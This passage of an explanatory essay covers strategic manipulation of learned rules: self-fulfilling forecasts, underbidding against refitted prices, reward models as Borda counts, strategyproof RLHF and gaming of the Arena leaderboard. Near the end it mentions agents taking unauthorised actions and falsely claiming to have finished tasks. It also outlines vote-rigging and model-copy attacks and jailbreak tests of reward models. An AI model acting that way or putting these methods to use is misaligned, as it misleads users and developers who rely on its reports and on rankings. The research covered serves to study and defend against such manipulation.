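2. If it names 49, those 49 people each see 48 others and don't contribute. The other 51 each see 49 and do. The next forecast therefore names those 51, each of whom sees 50 others and stops contributing.
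3. If it names any other number, nobody is the last person needed, so nobody contributes. The next forecast is that nobody will, and it is correct from then on.

If the first forecast is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, the group has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding in the long run. Small groups can do much better. In a group of three that needs two contributors, if the first forecast is that only A will contribute, then B and C contribute. The next forecast is that B and C will contribute, and it comes true. Six of the eight possible first forecasts lead to success.

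The theorem assumes that people believe the forecast completely, all respond at once, and contribute only if they expect their contribution to be decisive. Real groups probably wouldn't collapse so neatly. But simulations on networks where each person has their own group of neighbours also spent most of their time below the threshold as the networks grew. A forecaster with a perfect record may therefore have helped cause the failure it predicted.

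### What happens when people remember bad forecasts

Góis and colleagues then let people lose trust in the forecaster. Each person has their own expectation of how likely a neighbour is to contribute, and after every round they compare it with the forecast. By Bayes' rule,

new trust = t × F / (t × F + (1 − t) × E)

where t is the old trust, F is the probability that the forecast gave to what the neighbours did, and E is the probability that the person's own expectation gave to it. Suppose you trust the forecaster at 50%, the forecast gave your neighbour a 90% chance of contributing, and you had expected 60%. If the neighbour contributes, your trust rises to 60%. If not, it falls to 20%.

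Trust matters most when no accurate forecast leads everyone to succeed. In one example with three people, A's group is A and B, C's group is B and C, and B's group is all three. Each group needs two contributors. Everyone succeeds only if all three contribute, but then B regrets contributing, because A and C would have been enough for B's group. The only self-confirming forecast is that nobody will contribute.

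To get B to contribute, the forecaster has to make B doubt that one of the others will. Suppose the costs and risk are the same as before, B's trust in the forecaster is 50%, and without a forecast B expects each neighbour to contribute with 80% probability. The forecaster can persuade B by predicting that C will certainly contribute and that A has just under a 12% chance of contributing. All three then contribute. Because the forecast gave A's contribution such a low probability, B's trust falls to 16%, which is too low for any forecast to persuade B next time.

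The forecaster can regain trust by predicting that nobody will contribute. Nobody does, which surprises B, and trust jumps to 82%. By Góis and colleagues' formula, that is enough for three more successful rounds before the forecaster needs another failure. They prove that such a cycle is the best policy for maximizing the number of successful groups when each round counts for between 40% and 50% as much as the one before.

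For larger groups, Góis and colleagues trained neural networks to make the forecasts. They simulated games with 20 people connected in a network, each lasting 20 rounds. Models trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless a group needed only 20% or 30% of its members to contribute. Models trained on the number of successful groups led to more cooperation but made less accurate forecasts. When groups needed half their members to contribute, the researchers also trained models on mixtures of the two objectives to find the best compromises between them. When groups needed almost all their members, even the models trained for success did poorly, and on some networks of people no forecast can make every group succeed.

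One kind of forecasting network couldn't promote cooperation at all because it gave the same prediction to any two people in identical positions, and a group sometimes needs one of them to contribute and the other not to. A similar conflict arises in learned voting rules when two candidates are tied and the rule must treat them alike.

Ordinary retraining can't optimize for welfare in this game because it treats people's actions as fixed. Welfare depends only on those actions, so its gradient with respect to the forecast is zero. Góis and colleagues got around this by giving the training program the formula that the simulated people use to make decisions. A real forecaster would have to estimate that formula, and the experiments included no real groups.

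They consider it unethical to deliberately publish false forecasts, which would rule out the policy for the three people in a row. But when several forecasts would each come true if published, publishing any of them affects the result. An auditor can at least run the retraining from many starting forecasts and report the group's welfare at each point where it settles.

### A buyer who lowers the next price

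The people in Góis and colleagues' game react to forecasts but don't try to influence later ones. Buyers have a reason to influence later prices if a seller fits those prices to their past bids. The lone bidder in Abeille and colleagues' repeated auctions, whose values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, doubled its average gain by bidding half its value. An example with the same buyer can show how much this strategy costs the seller and how far the buyer can take it. Each month the seller posts a price for a large number of items, and the buyer gets every item for which it bids at least that price. The seller then sets next month's price at the one that would have earned the most on this month's bids.

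If the buyer is truthful, a price of p earns p × (1 − p) per item, which is highest at 0.5. If the buyer bids half its value, only a share 1 − 2p of its bids reach p, and p × (1 − 2p) is highest at 0.25. Once the price has adjusted, the averages per item are:

| The buyer bids | Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full value | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Half its value | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
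| A tenth of its value | 0.05 | 0.350 | 0.025 |

In each row the buyer gets the items it values at 0.5 or more, and surplus and revenue add up to 0.375. Underbidding therefore only moves money from the seller to the buyer. Nothing in this example prevents the buyer from bidding even less than half its value, so a seller who refits prices mechanically could end up with almost no revenue.

A single-round regret test doesn't detect this gain. Once the seller has posted a price, truthful bids win exactly the items the buyer values above that price, so a truthful buyer has zero regret every month. An and Du define regret for a rule with fixed parameters, but this gain comes from changing the parameters. At a price of 0.25, a buyer who bids half its value earns 0.031 less per item that month than a truthful buyer, because it misses the items it values between 0.25 and 0.5.

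Bidding half its value hurts the buyer in the first month, when the price is still 0.5, because it buys nothing and loses its usual surplus of 0.125. From the second month on, it gains 0.125 more each month than it would by bidding truthfully. The plan is worthwhile if the buyer values a gain next month more than half as much as the same gain this month. To find such a plan, an auditor has to treat the fitting procedure as part of the rule, simulate a bidding strategy over many months with refitting in between, and compare the buyer's total gain with what it would have earned by bidding truthfully.

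### Reducing the influence of past reports

One remedy is to limit how much any one agent can change the next rule. Suppose ten buyers like this one share a single price fitted to all their bids, and nine are truthful. If the tenth halves its bids, the price falls only to 0.45 and its surplus drops from 0.125 to 0.045. If it scales down its bids, its best choice is a cut of about 9%, which raises its surplus by about 1% over truthful bidding. But if all ten halve their bids, the price falls to 0.25 again. A shared price also fits poorly if the buyers' values differ widely.

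A seller can remove this incentive by fitting each buyer's price to the other buyers' bids. A buyer then can't change its own future prices, so bidding truthfully is optimal over any number of months, provided the others don't adjust their bids in response to its own. However, the prices suit unusual buyers less well. If one buyer's values are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and everyone else's between 0 and 1, the seller charges that buyer 0.5 instead of 1 and earns 0.375 per item instead of 0.5. Two buyers can still agree to lower each other's prices, and a seller with only one buyer has no other bids to use.

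The seller can also set a price in advance, for example from market research, and ignore later bids. Bidding truthfully is then optimal even for a single buyer, but the price may become outdated. If every buyer's values doubled, the seller would again earn 0.375 with the price fixed at 0.5, instead of 0.5 with an updated price.

Refitting less often is a compromise that reduces a buyer's incentive to underbid but doesn't remove it. For a buyer who values each month 5% less than the one before, halving its bids is profitable only if the seller refits at least once every 13 months. Slight underbidding is still slightly profitable at longer intervals, because the buyer seldom loses an item worth much more to it than the price.

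### Learning while keeping reports truthful

In some settings, a badly fitted rule gives people a reason to lie even within one round. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies an operator who pays several people to label images. The operator never learns the correct labels, so it can reward people only by comparing their reports. To set payments that make honesty worthwhile, it needs to know how people's observations are related, but it has to learn that from the same reports.

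Their method starts with payments that keep honesty optimal for a wide range of possible relationships. As reports come in, it narrows the range and lowers the payments. With N people and T rounds, the total overpayment compared with an operator who knew everything from the start grows roughly as N × √T. The average overpayment per round therefore falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. Han and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do better in the worst case. (They call the overpayment regret, which is different from a bidder's regret.)

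The guarantee is that honesty is very likely to be each person's best choice, provided the others are honest and people care only about their reward in the current round. Han and colleagues write that truthfulness is not a real difficulty when sellers learn reserve prices in second-price auctions, since truthful bidding stays optimal under any reserve. That holds for bidders who ignore the future or never return. The buyer who halves its bids returns and considers the future, and their method isn't designed to stop such a buyer.

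### Sharing supplies when only the recipients know their needs

Charities and governments often have to allocate supplies based on requests they can't check. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, model a planner who visits recipients one at a time, announces an allocation rule to each before hearing its request, and can't charge for supplies. In the model, each recipient wants as much as it needs, and anything beyond that is a burden.

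If the planner gives every clinic 60% of what it asks for, a clinic that needs 6 boxes will ask for 10. With a cap of 4 boxes, that clinic gets 4 whether it asks for 6 or 10, and a clinic that needs 3 gets 3 by asking for 3. Salamat and colleagues prove that a rule without randomness is truthful exactly when it gives each recipient the amount that recipient likes best from a set of possible amounts. For a cap, that set is every amount up to the limit.

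If surplus supplies are a heavy burden, the planner can sometimes do better than a cap by leaving some amounts off the menu, because a recipient with a small need won't exaggerate to get the next amount up. In one example, a menu with a gap scored about 0.37 on the planner's fairness measure, compared with about 0.35 for the best cap. The measure is based on the share of each recipient's need that the planner meets.

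Salamat and colleagues simulated 1,440 scenarios with three recipients to measure how ignoring exaggeration affects fairness. They took the rule that would be best if everyone were honest and applied it to recipients who exaggerated when it helped them. When supplies were 40% of expected need, the gap in the fairness measure averaged 36.4%. The gap was smaller when supplies were very scarce, because even large requests got little, and when supplies were plentiful, because nobody needed to exaggerate. The best truthful rule recovered only part of the loss because it uses a cap, which treats a clinic that needs 10 boxes like one that needs 5.

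In this model, the planner already knows how needs are distributed, and each recipient makes only one request. If clinics return every month and the planner sets the next cap from their past requests, they can manipulate the cap, as the buyer could manipulate fitted prices. The problem is worse here because a clinic that needs 6 boxes under a cap of 4 can ask for 10 without losing anything that month, whereas the buyer had to give up some purchases to lower the price. Setting each clinic's cap from other clinics' requests would remove that incentive for a clinic acting alone, but the planner would respond too slowly to an outbreak that affected only one clinic.

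## Ratings that train and rank language models

To improve a language model's answers, developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Public leaderboards use the same kind of choice to rank models. In both cases, the rater's report is the answer they pick, and a formula fitted to many such reports determines the outcome.

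### How a fitted score becomes a Borda count

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score u and predicts that a rater will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 raises an option's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

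The model treats disagreement between raters as chance. Real raters also differ for reasons the data don't record, such as their income or how they read the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by Borda count. Their theorem has four conditions:

- the number of comparisons is unlimited
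- every pair of answers is equally likely to come up
- the fit can give each answer any score at all
- the loss includes a penalty on large scores, so that a best fit always exists.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient is zero at the best fit. This makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, apart from a correction for the penalty. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted rate, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average win rate. This is also the Borda ranking, because Borda gives an answer one point for every answer a voter ranks below it.

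Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many of the five raters prefer each answer to each of the others.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

B ranks first, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. With a negligible penalty, the fitted model predicts that a rater will choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% of the raters do.

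A real reward model meets the conditions only roughly. It is trained on few ratings of any one answer and has to predict the scores of new answers from their text. Developers also don't choose pairs evenly. If they had compared only A and B, A would have won.

A Borda winner does not necessarily do the most good, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whose users have high incomes. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher. Most users gain slightly, but the poorest lose a great deal. The fitted scores rank answers by average utility if the unrecorded differences act like random noise with the same spread for every answer, but no method that uses only comparisons can recover that ranking in every case.

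Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect in a public dataset that mixes choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained on both kinds of choice preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices. When they instead estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end of its range, the 25.1% fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

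### A false choice between B and C

The three raters who prefer A can make it win by reporting the ranking A, C, B, which changes the totals to 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B. A would still win if only two of them did this, and would tie with B if only one did.

They can lower B's average win rate just by choosing C when they see it next to B, without misreporting any comparison that includes A. Someone who checked only the comparisons involving A would find nothing wrong. The trick is also risky, because C finishes one point from winning even though all five raters think it is worse than B.

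An and Du describe losses that imitate other voting rules, including Copeland's count of one-on-one wins. Under Copeland, A wins on the honest reports, and the two who prefer B can't change that because they already rank A last. A loss that imitates Copeland therefore removes their incentive to misreport, but it can't remove every such incentive because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to Copeland too.

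### Limiting the gain from exaggeration

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who care about how the trained model behaves. Each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One example has two raters and two features, which could be detail and brevity. The first rater values only detail and the second only brevity. One of the two answers scores 0.5 on both features, and the other scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on brevity.

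A system that maximises total reported utility picks the first answer, by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike brevity as much as they like detail, the first answer's reported total falls to 0.5 and the system picks the second. The first rater gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost as bad as possible by exaggerating about a feature nobody cares about.

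With k raters, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For five raters, that limit is 20%, however many comparisons each of them makes. The proof converts the feedback method into a voting rule and applies the impossibility results for voting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore aim for approximate strategyproofness, using medians:

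1. Fit separate feature weights to each rater's choices, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best when the medians take their least favourable values within the margins.

This works for the same reason that the median was robust to exaggeration when three people each reported a number. But it relies on the strong assumptions that utilities are linear in features the operator already knows, that honest choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the language model can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The two answers above violate the last assumption, because the only way to get more detail is to give up brevity.

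Under these assumptions, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so four times as many comparisons halve this maximum. The comparisons also have to cover everything the model might learn to do, not just the best behaviour, because a false report could push the model toward any of those behaviours.

The resulting loss of welfare has two parts. The first comes from using a median instead of an average, and it falls as more raters join. The second comes from estimation error and remains even if all the raters agree. The bound on this second part grows in proportion to the number of raters unless each rater makes more comparisons.

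Using the median can leave raters worse off on average. Suppose three raters each gain 0.2 from longer answers and two each lose 0.9. The median weight is 0.2, so the method makes answers longer, although the average effect is a loss of 0.24. The proof relies on the median approaching the average as more raters join, but in a large population split the same way, the median would stay at 0.2 and the average at −0.24.

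Other researchers have designed payments that make honest feedback worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. Their own method is not yet ready for use, because they leave non-linear reward functions to future work and the reward models for today's chatbots are neural networks.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and scales them so that a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote between them.

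A lot of money now depends on the ranking. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June. Its customers include AI developers, the kind of company whose models Arena ranks. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

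The scores at the top are very close. In the early September 2026 standings from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the first two models had 1507 and 1505 points, and all of the top ten were above 1492. A two-point lead means a visitor would prefer the leader to the runner-up 50.3% of the time.

Researchers have estimated how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank, using copies of past votes to avoid disturbing the real ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that a model in 129th place would need 126 votes to rise one place and 1,246 to rise fifty. These figures count only votes in contests that include the model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that only about 1% of contests do, so an attacker would have to go through more than 10,000 contests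 to raise the model one place.

Min and colleagues found an approach that needs far fewer false votes. It relies on the fact that votes between two other models also affect a model's rank, as in the example with A, B and C. On a record of 1.7 million votes, an attacker who used every contest could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of false votes. The attacker has to guess which models wrote the answers, but the guesses don't need to be perfect.

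Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, repeated the exercise on about 100,000 votes for 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 false votes moved a model up two or three places, and 10,000 could move some models up as many as 20. Models just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores were the easiest to move. The number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so by the same proportion, moving a model up two or three places there would take up to 100,000 false votes.

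They also tested two attacks that need no false votes. One adds copies of other models to the ranking. In the five-rater example, a second copy of C would raise B's lead over A from 1 point to 3, because B beats C with every rater and A doesn't. The other submits many questions on a subject the favoured model handles well. Each attack alone could raise some models by up to 15 places, and together they raised one by 45.

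Fleisig and colleagues tried to limit the first of these attacks by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The largest possible gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. They suggest countering skewed questions by grouping questions by subject or language and weighting each group equally.

### What the operator has changed

Min and colleagues told Arena about the problem in September 2024. Arena already looked for bots and discarded votes when an answer gave away its model's name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several further steps:

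- In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.
- In January 2026 it applied its checks for revealed identities more consistently and started removing duplicate votes from some image and video rankings. The rankings hardly changed.
- In March 2026 it limited voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt.
- In May 2026 it began counting votes from contests inserted into ordinary chats, and corrected for two biases it had found in them.

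Arena now also shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in the scores. A small gain in rank matters less to readers who look at this range, though people can still cast false votes.

These steps make crude attacks harder, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that false votes remain difficult to detect if an attacker spreads them across many users or mixes them with honest ones.

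### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can also improve its rank without false votes by choosing which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million contests and found that Arena let developers test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

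Picking the highest-scoring of several variants raises the score even when the variants are identical. If 27 equally good variants each had a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would on average be about 10 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

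Arena replied that the margins of error of the two identical models overlap. This is true, so the test found only ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher of two noisy scores biases the result in its own favour.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing 10 or 20 variants produced a gain of 50 to 100 points. Arena replies that this result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in.

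The disagreement is partly about which advantages to count. An advantage due to luck shrinks with new votes, as Arena argues, but the advantage of releasing the variant that voters like best remains. Arena regards helping developers find that variant as a benefit, which it is if the votes measure what users need. Even 11 points would matter in a ranking where the top ten models are within about 15 points of each other.

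Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive private results privately |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
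| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show visitors the models whose scores are least certain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | A public list |

Arena now also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This addresses luck but not selection. The list of retired models matters because removing a model can change the order of those that remain, as removing C does for A and B. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had stopped appearing in the contests without notice, while the official list included 47.

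### When developers train for the votes

False votes distort a ranking once, and an operator who finds them can delete them and recalculate the scores. Feedback between the leaderboard and developers is harder to undo because every vote may be honest. Certain answers raise a model's rank, so developers train models to give them, and the next votes compare the retrained models. The ranking rule thus affects the distribution of later votes through developers' responses, a dependence that Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map.

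Suppose visitors choose an answer with bullet points over an equally good plain one 60% of the time, which is worth about 70 points on Arena's scale. The first developer to switch to bullet points gains up to 70 points, but the advantage disappears once every developer has switched. If visitors then tire of bullet points, the same training counts against every model that had it. An auditor who studied only one month's votes would miss these changes.

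Meta responded in this way with Llama 4, entering a different version from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. Arena added the released version and now requires developers who want an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release.

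Developers also receive conversations from the leaderboard and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the leaderboard. It is still reasonable evidence that developers can train for this kind of question without improving much elsewhere.

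There is less evidence that the raters themselves change. When Arena inserted contests between models into ordinary chats, models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Raters may come to prefer the style they have just been reading, or those models may continue the conversation more smoothly.

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that uses people's votes and their actions, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Measures of behaviour also create incentives. One agent score rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September Arena changed that score to count every turn it could judge.

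### Whether raters care who wins

Most raters have no reason to make false choices. A contractor who earns a fixed amount per comparison gains nothing if A beats B, and is more likely to be careless than strategic. Arena describes the votes removed by its 2025 filter as arbitrary, which is consistent with this. Careless votes mostly add noise, rather than all pushing in one direction as strategic votes do. The studies of vote rigging simulated their attackers, so they show what a determined group could do but not how often anyone tries.

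The objection is weaker when the result affects the raters. The students in the college-admissions example give feedback on a chatbot they use, and a developer's employees can vote on a public leaderboard that affects their company's sales.

Fleisig and colleagues cite research on elections in two Pacific island states, which provides some evidence of how people with a stake in the outcome behave under Borda. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented that people there rank insincerely and nominate extra candidates, often with success. Nauru uses a variant that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second ½ and the third ⅓. People there try the same strategies, but seem to have much less success. A developer who replaces paid raters with its own users should therefore expect more strategic reports, and their effect will depend partly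 on the loss the developer chooses.
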